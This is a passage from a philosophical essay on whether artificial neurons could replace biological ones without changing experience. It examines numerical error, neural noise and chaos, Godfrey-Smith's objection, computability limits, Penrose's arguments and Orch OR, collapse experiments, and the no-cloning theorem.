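so *x* rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The exact solution is *x* = 1.1 × (1 − e^(−*t*/τ)), which reaches the threshold after 47.96 milliseconds.

A digital chip can't follow every instant of this curve. In the simplest method, named after Euler, it calculates the present rate of change, assumes that the rate stays the same for a short time *h*, and repeats:

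next *x* = *x* + *h* × (1.1 − *x*) / τ

If *h* is 1 millisecond, *x* goes from 0 to 0.055 and then to 0.107. These values are slightly too high, because the true rate falls during each step. The table shows how the error depends on *h*.

| Time step | *x* after 20 milliseconds | Error | First spike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 milliseconds | 0.7520 | 0.0566 | 45 milliseconds |
| 1 millisecond | 0.7057 | 0.0103 | 47 milliseconds |
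| 0.1 milliseconds | 0.6963 | 0.0010 | 47.9 milliseconds |
| 0.01 milliseconds | 0.6954 | 0.0001 | 47.95 milliseconds |
| Exact solution | 0.6953 | none | 47.96 milliseconds |

Making the step ten times shorter makes the error about ten times smaller, and with better methods the error shrinks even faster. The chip also rounds its numbers, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so rounding adds very little error here.

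The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard model of how a spike arises, have three more variables, which track how far the cell's sodium and potassium channels have opened or closed. A computer can step through them in the same way, though it needs short time steps during a spike because the voltage changes quickly.

Whether the remaining error matters depends on how much the real voltage fluctuates. If the distance from 0 to 1 in the model stands for 15 millivolts, the error with the shortest step is about 1.5 microvolts. Heat alone makes a real membrane's voltage fluctuate by about √(*kT*/*C*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature and *C* the membrane's capacitance. For a neuron with a capacitance of 100 picofarads at body temperature, that is 6.5 microvolts. Random opening and closing of channels adds more noise. The noise in Brian 2's example makes *x* vary by about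 0.015, which is 150 times the error.

The voltage also changes in small steps, because charge crosses the membrane one ion at a time. Each ion changes the voltage of such a cell by a little under two billionths of a volt.

An analog part would avoid the objection from continuity. A circuit made of a capacitor and a resistor obeys the same equation as the model neuron, and its voltage varies as smoothly as a cell's does. Chalmers describes digital chips, but his argument doesn't require them. An analog part would still differ slightly from the original neuron, because it would have its own noise and its components would be slightly off their intended values. A second living neuron put in place of the first wouldn't match perfectly either.

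### Errors that grow

Small errors don't always stay small. A neuron whose voltage comes within a few microvolts of the threshold either fires or doesn't, and a spike then affects thousands of other cells. In some systems, tiny differences grow exponentially, which mathematicians call sensitive dependence on initial conditions. If a difference starts at δ₀ and grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 10 milliseconds, then after *t* milliseconds it is

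δ = δ₀ × e^(*t*/10)

A mismatch of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself when e^(*t*/10) reaches a million, which takes 10 × ln(1,000,000), or about 140 milliseconds. Making the chip a million times more accurate would delay this by only another 140 milliseconds.

But the original neuron would match its own earlier behavior no better if we could rewind the brain and run it again with different thermal noise. This noise shifts the voltage by 6.5 microvolts, about one part in 2,300 of the 15 millivolts between reset and threshold. If the difference grew at the same rate, the rerun would differ completely from the first run after about 77 milliseconds.

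Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, ran a detailed computer model of a small piece of rat cortex twice from the same complete saved state, changing only the random noise. This can't be done with a living brain. The model has 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in runs that had started from different states.

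They then removed the randomness and added a single extra spike in one neuron. The activity still diverged, though more slowly. Even a nudge that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually made it diverge. The network amplified these disturbances, which soon died away in simulations where each neuron received a fixed recording of its inputs and so couldn't affect the others.

So no artificial neuron could keep Joe's brain on exactly the course it would have taken with the old cell. But if this disqualified the artificial neuron, it would also disqualify the old cell, because noise would keep that cell from repeating its own behavior exactly.

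### Chalmers's noise band

Chalmers makes a similar point in *The Conscious Mind* (p. 331), in reply to the objection that a discrete system might lack abilities that a continuous brain has. Biological systems contain background noise, so they can depend on only a limited amount of precision. He suggests that noise would obscure any detail finer than one part in 10¹⁰, and that we could approximate the brain to one part in 10²⁰ to be safe. The simulation might still behave differently from the brain on a given occasion, but only in a way the brain might have behaved if the noise had been slightly different. We could also simulate the noise. He concludes that a close approximation is enough to duplicate the brain's cognitive capacities.

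His levels of precision are very cautious, because thermal jitter of one part in a few thousand would mask errors far larger than one part in 10¹⁰.

A mathematical result supports the claim that noise removes the advantage of continuity. In *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, Maass and Orponen (1998) studied systems whose states vary continuously within fixed bounds. These systems receive a sequence of inputs and give a yes-or-no answer, which must be correct with some fixed probability above one half. Maass and Orponen proved that with any reasonable kind of noise, however slight, such a system can answer only questions that a finite automaton could answer. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of separate states, like the eight-state button-and-lamp machine.

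For example, a finite automaton can tell whether someone has pressed a button an even number of times, because it needs only two states. If the sequence of presses can be any length, it can't always tell whether someone has pressed a red button exactly as often as a green one, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. An analog system without noise could store that difference in ever finer divisions of a single voltage. Noise blurs the fine divisions, so only a limited number are usable.

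According to *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*, analog models without noise can do anything a digital computer with unlimited memory can, and more if their constants are arbitrary real numbers. But when the noise resembles a bell curve, the limits are tighter than in the general theorem, and the answer can depend only on a fixed number of the most recent inputs.

The theorem applies to networks of noisy spiking neurons, including ones whose spikes can occur at any instant within a time window. Maass and Orponen also give an upper limit on how many states the automaton needs, although the limit may be enormous. The theorem is good support for Chalmers's claim about capacities but weaker evidence about functional organization, because a single automaton, like the lookup table for an entire person, can give the same answers as a whole network without having any parts that correspond to neurons.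 To preserve the organization, a designer would have to approximate each neuron separately and keep the connections among them.

### How wide is the band?

Chalmers replies that an artificial neuron only has to match the original to within the original's noise. A crude part might therefore be enough if neurons are very noisy, but not if they are precise. There is evidence both that neurons are very noisy and that they are precise.

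Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested how consistently single neurons in slices of rat cortex respond to the same input. They repeatedly injected the same electrical current into a cell and compared the spike times. When the current was constant for 0.9 seconds, the time of the first spike varied between trials with a standard deviation of about 0.6 milliseconds. Small variations in the intervals between spikes added up, and by the last spike the standard deviation was about 31 milliseconds.

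With a fluctuating current, meant to resemble the input from many synapses, all ten cells could repeat the timing of nearly all their spikes to within a millisecond. Each sharp rise in the current tended to trigger a spike at a definite moment, so timing errors no longer built up from one spike to the next. Occasionally a spike still appeared, disappeared or moved by tens of milliseconds.

A living brain supplies fluctuating input, so this experiment suggests that a chip would have to time its spikes to within about a millisecond. In the simple model above, time steps of a millisecond or less are short enough for this precision. But Mainen and Sejnowski had blocked the synapses with drugs to study spike generation alone, and synapses are much less reliable. Nolte and colleagues cite measurements from slices of one type of large cortical neuron, in which a spike made a synapse release transmitter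 only about half the time. The estimate for the same cells in a living brain is about 10 percent. In Nolte and colleagues' simulations, synaptic noise made the two runs diverge far more than the other noise sources did.

They also added random current to every neuron in the model. The activity diverged faster only when this noise moved a neuron's voltage by more than about 1 millivolt. If living cortex is similar, random voltage errors below that size in an artificial neuron would not make the network less predictable.

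Recordings from living animals point in both directions. Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) compared neurons in slices with neurons in living brains, where firing is much more variable, and found evidence that the mechanism that generates spikes isn't noisy in living brains either. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice as they felt objects with their whiskers. More than 70 percent of the spikes came in brief periods, lasting milliseconds, after a whisker touched something. The number of spikes often varied as little as it possibly could. (Some variation is unavoidable, because a cell that averages 0.3 spikes per touch can't fire three tenths of a spike.)

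London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, studied the rat's whisker area and reached the opposite conclusion, that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire and not on exactly when. They found that one extra spike in a single neuron leads to about 28 additional spikes among the cells it connects to. From this they calculated that the cortex must generate voltage fluctuations of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts that carry no information, which is hundreds of times larger than the thermal jitter of a membrane.

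The extra spikes make it hard to preserve a brain's exact activity, because a single mistake by one chip would soon change what many other cells do. It should be easier to preserve only what the brain might have done, since a brain with so much noise must already cope with extra and missing spikes.

However, one neuron's activity can still have a detectable effect despite the noise. *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* reports that when researchers induced spikes in one neuron in awake mice, the spikes quickly excited a wide area of cortex, and the pattern of the response still revealed which neuron they had come from. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites experiments in which stimulating a single neuron in the motor cortex moved a whisker. A single faulty chip could therefore visibly affect behavior.

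*Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* describes a continuing debate over whether spike counts or spike times carry the information. Nolte and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the evidence. When they gave their model the kind of input a rat's whiskers produce, many neurons fired at similar times from run to run, some with millisecond precision, even though the voltages kept diverging. Joe is watching a basketball game, so his senses constantly guide his brain activity in this way. The band is probably narrower when a neuron is responding to a sudden event than when it is idling, and a good replacement would have to be precise at the moments when the original neuron would be.

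### Godfrey-Smith's objection

Godfrey-Smith objects to the idea that a brain could have a perfect functional duplicate. At a fine enough grain, any two systems differ. A process might take a millisecond longer in one, or two parallel processes might be slightly less synchronized. He thinks the question of how closely the timing must match in a "perfect" duplicate is ill-posed, because functional similarity comes only in degrees.

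He says functionalists have tended to overlook this because they ignore time. Microsoft Word runs on many machines, faster on some than on others, and philosophers have thought of minds in the same way. In a more recent book, *Reality+*, Chalmers says a simulation would include any physical process that makes a difference to how the brain functions. Godfrey-Smith replies that an extra millisecond *is* a difference, though a tiny one. If the process is the basis of an experience, the experience also differs slightly.

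Each replacement would therefore change the brain a little. These small differences would accumulate and affect behavior too. Joe might start a word slightly later or lift his arm a millimeter higher. Godfrey-Smith argues that there is therefore no reason to think experience stays the same through a slow replacement. It could change "first a little, then a lot", and the changes could include fading.

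When Godfrey-Smith presented these ideas in a talk, Chalmers answered with the passage about noise. Godfrey-Smith accepts that noise plays this role in living systems, but he replies that the noise is itself a feature of how neurons function, so a system with less noise, or a different kind, is functionally different. He adds that because neurons keep changing through their own activity, comparing one response of the neuron with one response of the chip doesn't show how far the two will diverge over time.

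To judge whether a replacement changes something, he compares a history in which chips replace the neurons with one in which the neurons stay. This comparison is needed because a person's brain changes during a slow replacement anyway, as time passes and experiences accumulate.

Block objects to replacement arguments on other grounds. He thinks that even if the replacement didn't change behavior, inferring that experience couldn't change would beg the question. Godfrey-Smith more or less agrees, but he considers the problem of grain more basic, because Block's objection grants that the system could keep working in exactly the same way.

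Godfrey-Smith's point about grain seems right, but it shows little by itself. If a millisecond's difference in function brings only a tiny difference in experience, then a brain whose functions all match to within a millisecond should have nearly the same experiences as the original. Saying "bright red" a millisecond late doesn't change the report. For Joe's experience to fade almost completely, either the functional differences must become large, in which case he would probably start to talk differently, or experience must depend on something besides function. Godfrey-Smith thinks the biology of nervous systems matters, but he gives separate evidence for that and says his objection to replacement arguments doesn't establish it.

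His claim that differences accumulate is more serious. Because of sensitive dependence, the two histories will diverge, but so would two histories with the same neurons and different noise. Only a difference between the histories that noise alone wouldn't produce would count against the chips.

### Matching the probabilities

An artificial part can keep every output within the noise band and still fail to match the neuron's behavior. Suppose a living synapse releases transmitter in response to 10 percent of spikes. An artificial synapse that never releases any would stay within the band on every spike, because the living synapse might also have failed to release on that spike. But the probability that the living synapse would fail 100 times in a row is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so a long run of responses would reveal the fault even though no single response would.

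A better standard is that the part should give each possible response with the same probability as the neuron. This has to include how the neuron changes with use. Suppose that a neuron is in state *s* and receives input *u*. Its behavior can be described by the probabilities

*P*(*y*, *s*′ | *s*, *u*)

that it will produce output *y* and end up in the new state *s*′. Any effect of past activity, such as a synapse that has grown stronger or a store of transmitter that has run low, is part of the state. The artificial neuron can have quite different internal states, as long as it gives every possible sequence of outputs the same probability for every possible sequence of inputs.

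This standard is coherent, and it meets both of Godfrey-Smith's points about noise. It requires the chip to reproduce the neuron's noise, and it compares whole histories instead of single operations. It also gives a less arbitrary answer to his question about grain. A timing difference of one millisecond matters if and only if it changes the probability of some sequence of spikes.

If every part meets the standard exactly, so does the whole brain. If the noise in each part is independent of the noise in the others, the probability of a change in the whole brain is the product of the probabilities for its parts, so replacing a part with one that has the same probabilities leaves the product the same. (If neighboring neurons share a source of noise, such as a fluctuating chemical concentration, the designer has to treat that source as another component or as an input to both.) Joe would then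 be exactly as likely as the original person to exclaim about the bright uniforms, and exactly as likely to complain that they looked dull. That is enough for Chalmers to make it seem strange that Joe's experience could fade without his noticing.

What counts as noise depends on what we hold fixed when we ask whether a neuron "might have" responded differently to the same input. If we hold fixed the position of every molecule in the neuron, there may be little or no band of possible responses. If we hold fixed only its recent inputs, the band is wide, but it includes variation that has causes elsewhere in the brain. The experiments with mice show how easy it is to mistake variation that has a cause for noise. Spikes in the cortex had often looked random, but much of the randomness disappeared when Hires and colleagues tracked exactly when each whisker touched something. A designer who built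 the apparent randomness into the chips would have replaced a signal about touch with noise.

The natural standard is that a replacement need not reproduce fluctuations, such as thermal jitter, that carry no information about anything the brain has received or done. Identifying those fluctuations in a particular neuron would be extremely hard, because nobody can repeat a moment to see what else the cell might have done. This makes a match hard to verify, but it doesn't make one physically impossible.

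Noise causes a separate problem for Chalmers's switch argument, because a neural circuit and its silicon double would soon be in different states if they had the same inputs but different noise. In Nolte and colleagues' model, the voltages of corresponding neurons were only weakly correlated between runs with identical sensory input. Flipping the switch would therefore suddenly change the pattern of activity reaching the rest of the brain, which is a change in function and might be noticeable. To avoid this, Chalmers would have to keep copying the active circuit's state into the idle one until the switch. Gradual replacement needs similar copying, but only once for each chip.

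### Small biases in billions of parts

Real parts would match the probabilities only approximately, and in the worst case their errors add up. If each chip's probabilities are off by at most ε at each time step, the probabilities for the whole brain's history can be off by as much as ε times the number of chips times the number of steps. With 86 billion chips and ten seconds of one-millisecond steps, guaranteeing a total error below 1 percent would require an ε of about 10⁻¹⁷, a precision that no one could build into a part or verify by testing.

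But this guarantee covers every detail of every neuron's activity, and most of those details make no difference to what a person says or does. When something relies on the combined activity of many neurons, the effect of the chips' errors on it depends on whether those errors tend to go in the same direction.

Suppose a region contains a million neurons that each fire five times a second, independently of one another. In ten seconds they produce about 50 million spikes, and chance makes this total vary by about 7,000. If chips replace the neurons and every chip fires 0.1 percent too often, they produce 50,000 extra spikes, about seven times the chance variation. Nobody could detect this by watching one chip for ten seconds, because it would produce an average of 50.05 spikes instead of 50, with a chance variation of about seven. If each chip is instead equally likely, independently of the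 others, to fire 0.1 percent too often or 0.1 percent too rarely, the errors nearly cancel, and the total is typically off by only about 50 spikes.

Small biases within the noise band could add up across billions of parts, but an extra 0.1 percent may not matter. Real neurons don't fire independently, so the activity of a living region varies by much more than 7,000 spikes. Sleepiness, coffee and a slight fever presumably change that activity by more than 0.1 percent without making experience fade.

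A somewhat larger bias could be dangerous, though, if the brain is near a tipping point. Nolte and colleagues varied the amount of calcium in the fluid around their model neurons, which affects how readily synapses release transmitter. At 1.25 millimolar, the model behaved much like living cortex. At higher levels, it abruptly switched to bursts of activity across the whole network and could no longer respond differently to different inputs. A million artificial synapses that all released transmitter slightly too readily might have the same effect on the living tissue around them, even if each one seemed normal.

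A shared bias is at least the easiest kind of error to find, because it shows up in averages. Engineers could compare thousands of chips with thousands of neurons of the same type and adjust the chips until the averages agreed. They could never remove the bias completely, but each round of measurement could shrink it, and no law of nature seems to prevent them from making it too small to affect behavior.

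Errors in how a part changes with use are harder to correct because they compound. If a living synapse grows 1 percent stronger each time a certain event occurs, it is 2.70 times as strong after 100 events. An artificial synapse that grows 1.1 percent stronger each time is 2.99 times as strong, a difference of about 10 percent. Living synapses can't grow without limit, and other processes in the cell tend to counteract their growth, so a good replacement would need those processes too. Such errors have little time to build up in Chalmers's few seconds. Over years, a person with slightly different learning rules could end up with different memories and habits, and Godfrey-Smith's warning about accumulation would fully apply.

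## What if neurons do something no computer can compute?

Better engineering could shrink all of these errors. But if a neuron follows a rule that no program can compute, extra speed, memory and precision won't let a digital chip follow it too. Chalmers says there is little evidence that neurons follow such rules, and that the principle of organizational invariance would be unaffected if they did.

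### A neuron that solves the halting problem

A function is computable if some step-by-step procedure gives the right output for every input, however long it takes. The standard example of an uncomputable function comes from the halting problem. This function takes the text of a computer program as input and outputs "yes" if the program would eventually stop and "no" if it would run forever.

It is often obvious whether a program will eventually stop. A program that only prints one word will, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number won't. But suppose a program checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and stops when it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unproven claim from 1742, is false. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly determine whether every program will stop.

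Now imagine a neuron that receives the text of a program as a long train of spikes. Within a second of the last spike, it fires once if the program would eventually stop and twice if it would run forever. An engineer builds a digital chip to replace this neuron. Anyone who knows how the chip works can then write a program called Contrary, which does the following:

1. It calculates what the chip would do on receiving the text of Contrary.
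2. If the chip would fire once, Contrary runs forever.
3. If the chip would fire twice, Contrary stops.

If the chip receives Contrary's text and fires once, Contrary runs forever, so the neuron would have fired twice. If the chip fires twice, Contrary stops, so the neuron would have fired once. The chip is wrong either way. Step 1 is legitimate because programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own text. The engineer could add Contrary to the chip's memory as a special case, but that would make it a different chip, and someone could write a new Contrary for it, even if it had unlimited memory.

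### How much this excludes

The proof works only if inputs can be any length. Suppose the neuron receives only programs of up to 20 binary digits. A chip could match it perfectly using a table with one answer for each of the 2,097,150 possible programs. The rule is computable because a correct table exists, even if nobody knows what to write in it. Filling it in can be very hard. In 2024, an online collaboration settled which of the roughly 17 trillion Turing machines (simple abstract computers) with five states and two symbols eventually stop when they start on a blank tape.

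A living neuron also has a limited number of possible inputs. Suppose it has 10,000 synapses and responds only to whether each one delivers a spike in a given millisecond. In 80 years it receives about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ of these yes-or-no signals, so it has 2 to the power of 2.5 × 10¹⁶ possible input histories, a huge but finite number. Chemical concentrations and voltages add more possibilities, but the total stays finite because noise limits how small a difference the cell can detect.

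A neuron could still do something noncomputable if its properties had unlimited precision. Suppose its threshold lies somewhere in a 15-millivolt range, and its exact position, written in binary, lists the answers to the halting problem. Each digit is 1 if the corresponding program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. No computer could calculate this number. But thermal jitter of 6.5 microvolts obscures everything after about the 11th digit. Averaging many readings would help, but each further digit requires four times as many, so reaching the 50th would take around 3 × 10²³ readings, or about 10 trillion years at a thousand readings per second. A chip that stored the first dozen digits would therefore work as well as the neuron.

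A rule can be computable in this sense and still be too complicated for any chip. With 300 yes-or-no inputs, the table has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all rules with *n* such inputs need a circuit with roughly 2*ⁿ*/*n* switches, so for most rules with 300 inputs, no circuit is small enough to build. No digital chip could replace a neuron that followed one of these rules, just as none could replace a neuron that solved the halting problem. But known physics gives no reason to expect such a neuron. As far as anyone knows, a computer with enough time could use the known laws to calculate what a cell's atoms will do, and the program would be vastly shorter than the table. The objection therefore works only if neurons follow a law of nature unlike the ones we know.

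Randomness in neurons wouldn't rule out artificial replacements. No program could predict a truly random release of transmitter, but an artificial synapse only has to match the probabilities, and it can do that with its own source of noise, such as the amplified thermal voltage of a resistor. Randomness also wouldn't let neurons solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. If a machine that tossed coins gave the right answer more than half the time for every program, an ordinary computer could solve the problem by working through all the possible tosses and choosing the more frequent answer, which has been proved impossible.

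### Penrose's argument from mathematics

The physicist and mathematician Roger Penrose thinks that brains do depend on an unknown, noncomputable law. His main reason comes from mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could check) is consistent and covers basic arithmetic, some true statement about numbers is unprovable in it. Penrose applies this to mathematicians in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, the argument is this:

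1. Suppose that a program produces everything a mathematician could ever establish. The program corresponds to some formal system, F.
2. The mathematician trusts F, because its methods are her own, so she knows that F is consistent.
3. She can therefore see that Gödel's unprovable statement for F is true.
4. F can't prove that statement, so she can do something that the program can't, which contradicts step 1.

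The standard objection is to step 2. Hilary Putnam pointed out that the program might be too long for anyone to understand. The mathematician could trust each of her methods without being able to recognize that F combines them, and then she wouldn't know which statement to believe. She may also be unable to establish that F is consistent, since Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. And she sometimes makes mistakes, so F may not be consistent. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their mistakes and that he is concerned with what they could establish in principle. Most logicians who have written about the argument reject it.

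Even if Penrose's argument succeeded, it would show little about Joe at his basketball game. A mathematician proves only a finite number of theorems in her life, and a table could list them. Penrose's conclusion is about what she could do with unlimited time, so it doesn't follow that a digital chip would make a detectable mistake within a few seconds.

### Collapse in microtubules

Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't give Penrose the uncomputable process he needs, because a digital computer can calculate what a quantum system will do, although it may take impossibly long. He therefore looks to collapse, also called state reduction, which physicists don't fully understand. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being here and being there, but a measurement finds it in only one of them. Collapse is the change from the combination to the single state.

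Penrose proposes that gravity causes collapse. A mass in two places at once would curve space and time in two different ways, and he argues that such a combination is unstable. It should last for about

τ = ħ / *E*

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *E* is a gravitational energy that measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ. Larger masses have a larger *E* and collapse sooner.

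Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed this into a theory of consciousness called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. The theory involves microtubules, hollow protein tubes 24 nanometers wide that act as scaffolding inside cells. They are built from tubulin, a protein that can take more than one shape. In Orch OR, many tubulins enter a shared superposition of shapes, gravity collapses it in a way no computer can compute, and the outcome influences when neurons fire. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, calculate that a superposition of a billion tubulins, spread over about a thousand neurons, would collapse after half a second. Twenty times as many would collapse in 25 milliseconds, which Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, report as the figure Penrose and Hameroff first used.

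The superposition has to survive that long in warm, wet tissue. When a molecule bounces off a particle that is in a superposition of two places, it carries away information about where the particle is. After that, the particle behaves for practical purposes as if it were in one place or the other. Physicists call this decoherence.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long quantum superpositions in the brain would last. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions on both sides at once. Collisions would destroy the superposition of a single ion in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and that of a million ions in a millionth of that time, or 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For an electrical disturbance in two places at once along a microtubule, Tegmark got 10⁻¹³ seconds.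 Neurons fire and people think on timescales of a thousandth of a second or longer, so he concluded that the brain processes involved in thinking are classical, meaning that quantum superpositions play no part in them.

Hagan and his co-authors agree with Tegmark about firing neurons but say that his microtubule calculation is about a different theory. He assumed that the two positions were at least 24 nanometers apart, while Orch OR separates atomic nuclei by only about their own width, some ten million times less. They also treat tubulin as having positive and negative ends, not a net charge, and account for the surrounding water, which weakens electrical forces. With these corrections, they estimate a time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, or 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds if a gel of the protein actin shields the microtubules. They add that Tegmark's formula can't be right in general, because it makes superpositions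 decay faster as the temperature falls.

The reply shows that 10⁻¹³ seconds isn't a fair figure for Orch OR. But the corrected time is still at least 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond collapse without the shielding, and too short for a half-second collapse even with it. The corrected formula also describes the effect of only one nearby ion. A billion tubulins have an enormous number of ions close by, and each would carry away some information about the shared superposition, so the superposition should decohere faster than the estimate suggests. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, dispute parts of both calculations and conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence. According to the review *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, nobody has demonstrated quantum processing in the microtubules of a living brain.

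### Testing gravity-related collapse

Physicists have also looked for signs of gravity-related collapse outside the brain. Lajos Diósi independently arrived at the same formula for the collapse time and added equations for how collapse happens. In his version, random collapses constantly jostle particles, which makes charged particles give off faint radiation. Halving *R*₀, the size of the region over which a particle's mass is spread, increases the radiation eightfold.

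Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, searched for this radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountains in Italy, where rock blocks most cosmic rays. In about 62 days they recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, compared with 506 expected from known sources. They concluded, with 95 percent probability, that *R*₀ is greater than 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters. Penrose sets *R*₀ by how far the nuclei in the crystal spread out, which gives only 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters. At that value, the paper's formula predicts about 144,000 events from collapse alone.

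So Diósi's equations and Penrose's value for *R*₀ can't both be right. But some of the physicists who ran the experiment, including Diósi, warn against a broader conclusion. In *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026), Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues report that a dark-matter detector, XENONnT, has since raised the lower limit on *R*₀ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters. They also say Penrose's formula for the collapse time "was not tested at all", because he never specified how collapse happens and his argument by itself doesn't predict radiation. A direct test would require putting a fairly large object into a superposition and measuring how long the superposition lasts. Others have proposed equations that predict no radiation, such as the model in *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025), in which collapse is entirely deterministic.

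Gravity-related collapse needn't be noncomputable, which matters more for neuron replacement. Diósi's collapses are random, with probabilities that a computer can calculate, so a chip with a noise source could imitate them. If collapse followed a deterministic equation instead, a computer could presumably approximate that too. Penrose needs a collapse that is neither computable nor merely random, and since he has given no equations for one, nobody knows what to look for.

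### Microtubules and anesthesia

Most of the recent evidence that supporters of Orch OR cite is about anesthetics. If consciousness depends on microtubules, anesthetic gases might work by disturbing them, and a drug that stabilizes microtubules might make the gases less effective.

Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on eight rats. They gave the rats the anesthetic isoflurane and measured how long until a rat on its back failed to turn over within 30 seconds. After an injection of epothilone B, which stabilizes microtubules, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (*p* = 0.0016), and seven of the eight had longer average times.

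All the sessions with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the rats might have become used to isoflurane. The researchers estimated that this tolerance could account for 40 seconds at most. But four rats that hadn't received the drug also slowed down by 69 seconds over about 70 days of repeated anesthesia. And when the researchers excluded eight outliers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drug's effect was about 13 to 43 seconds, mostly below the 40 seconds they had allowed for tolerance.

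Ma and Wang report that a later study in mice broadly replicated and extended the result with other drugs, and that surgical patients who had taken similar drugs for cancer showed altered sensitivity to anesthetic gases. They still want larger studies from independent laboratories, with the analysis registered in advance. Michael Wiest, who co-wrote the rat study, is more confident. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025), he says that Orch OR specifically predicts that anesthetics act on microtubules.

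Other theories can accommodate that too. Microtubules carry materials around the cell, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that an anesthetic might weaken synapses by interfering with this transport, without any quantum effect.

Experiments on microtubules in solution are more relevant to quantum effects. When light gives energy to one part of a microtubule, the energy can move along it. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the energy typically traveled 6.6 nanometers, and the anesthetics isoflurane and etomidate reduced this to 5.8 and 5.6 nanometers. Ma and Wang consider a quantum explanation of this movement more natural than a purely classical one. But 6.6 nanometers is less than the 8-nanometer length of a single tubulin unit, and Orch OR needs superpositions that extend across a thousand neurons. Other researchers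 have found that many light-absorbing units in a microtubule network can emit light cooperatively. In *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, the idea that anesthetics disrupt this cooperation is a prediction for future experiments to test.

None of these experiments tests whether anything in a microtubule is noncomputable. Anesthetics could act on microtubules without quantum effects, and quantum effects could occur there without gravity-related collapse. A digital chip could in principle reproduce a neuron's function in either case.

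### Artificial but not digital

If Penrose and Hameroff are right that a noncomputable collapse in microtubules helps determine when neurons fire, a digital chip couldn't be relied on to replace a neuron, but some other artificial part might. Living neurons would show that it is physically possible for a small, warm object to use this process, and an artificial neuron could use it too. Its designer wouldn't have to calculate the outcome, just as a sundial shows the time without calculating where the sun is.

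The part might not need tubulin. In Penrose's formula, the collapse time depends on how mass is arranged, not on whether the mass belongs to a protein. Another material might work if its pieces could move in similar ways and it could protect their superpositions. If only tubulin worked, a designer could put real microtubules in an otherwise silicon part and use ordinary electronics for the cell's computable functions.

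But Penrose and Hameroff think experience consists in these collapses, so they would expect it to continue after such parts replaced neurons, as long as the parts produced the collapses.

### Copying a quantum state

Quantum mechanics raises a separate problem that has nothing to do with computability. The no-cloning theorem, which William Wootters, Wojciech Zurek and Dennis Dieks proved in 1982, says that no machine can copy every unknown quantum state. The proof is short. Suppose a machine copies two states perfectly, so that |0⟩ becomes |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ becomes |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum evolution is linear, which means that whatever happens to each part of a superposition happens to the whole. If the machine receives |0⟩ + |1⟩ (leaving out a numerical factor), it must therefore produce

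|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩

But two separate copies of the original would be

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩) = |0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩

These are different states, so the machine has failed. Measuring the original first doesn't help, because measurement generally disturbs an unknown state and reveals only part of it.

The theorem could affect neuron replacement because each chip has to take over its neuron's current state. Most of what seems to matter about that state is classical, such as the number of receptors at a synapse or the voltage across the membrane, and the theorem doesn't forbid copying it. If Tegmark is right about firing neurons, whether a neuron is firing affects its surroundings almost immediately, so that information is already available outside the cell. The theorem would matter only if the neuron's later behavior depended on an unknown quantum state that its surroundings hadn't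 yet disturbed.

Even then, replacement wouldn't require a copy. Physicists can transfer an unknown quantum state from one object to another by quantum teleportation, which destroys the state in the original. Since the old neuron is removed anyway, teleportation would in principle be enough for the fading argument. It would be more awkward for Chalmers's switch argument, where a neural circuit and its silicon double are supposed to be in matching states at the same time. He would have to transfer the quantum state each time someone flipped the switch.

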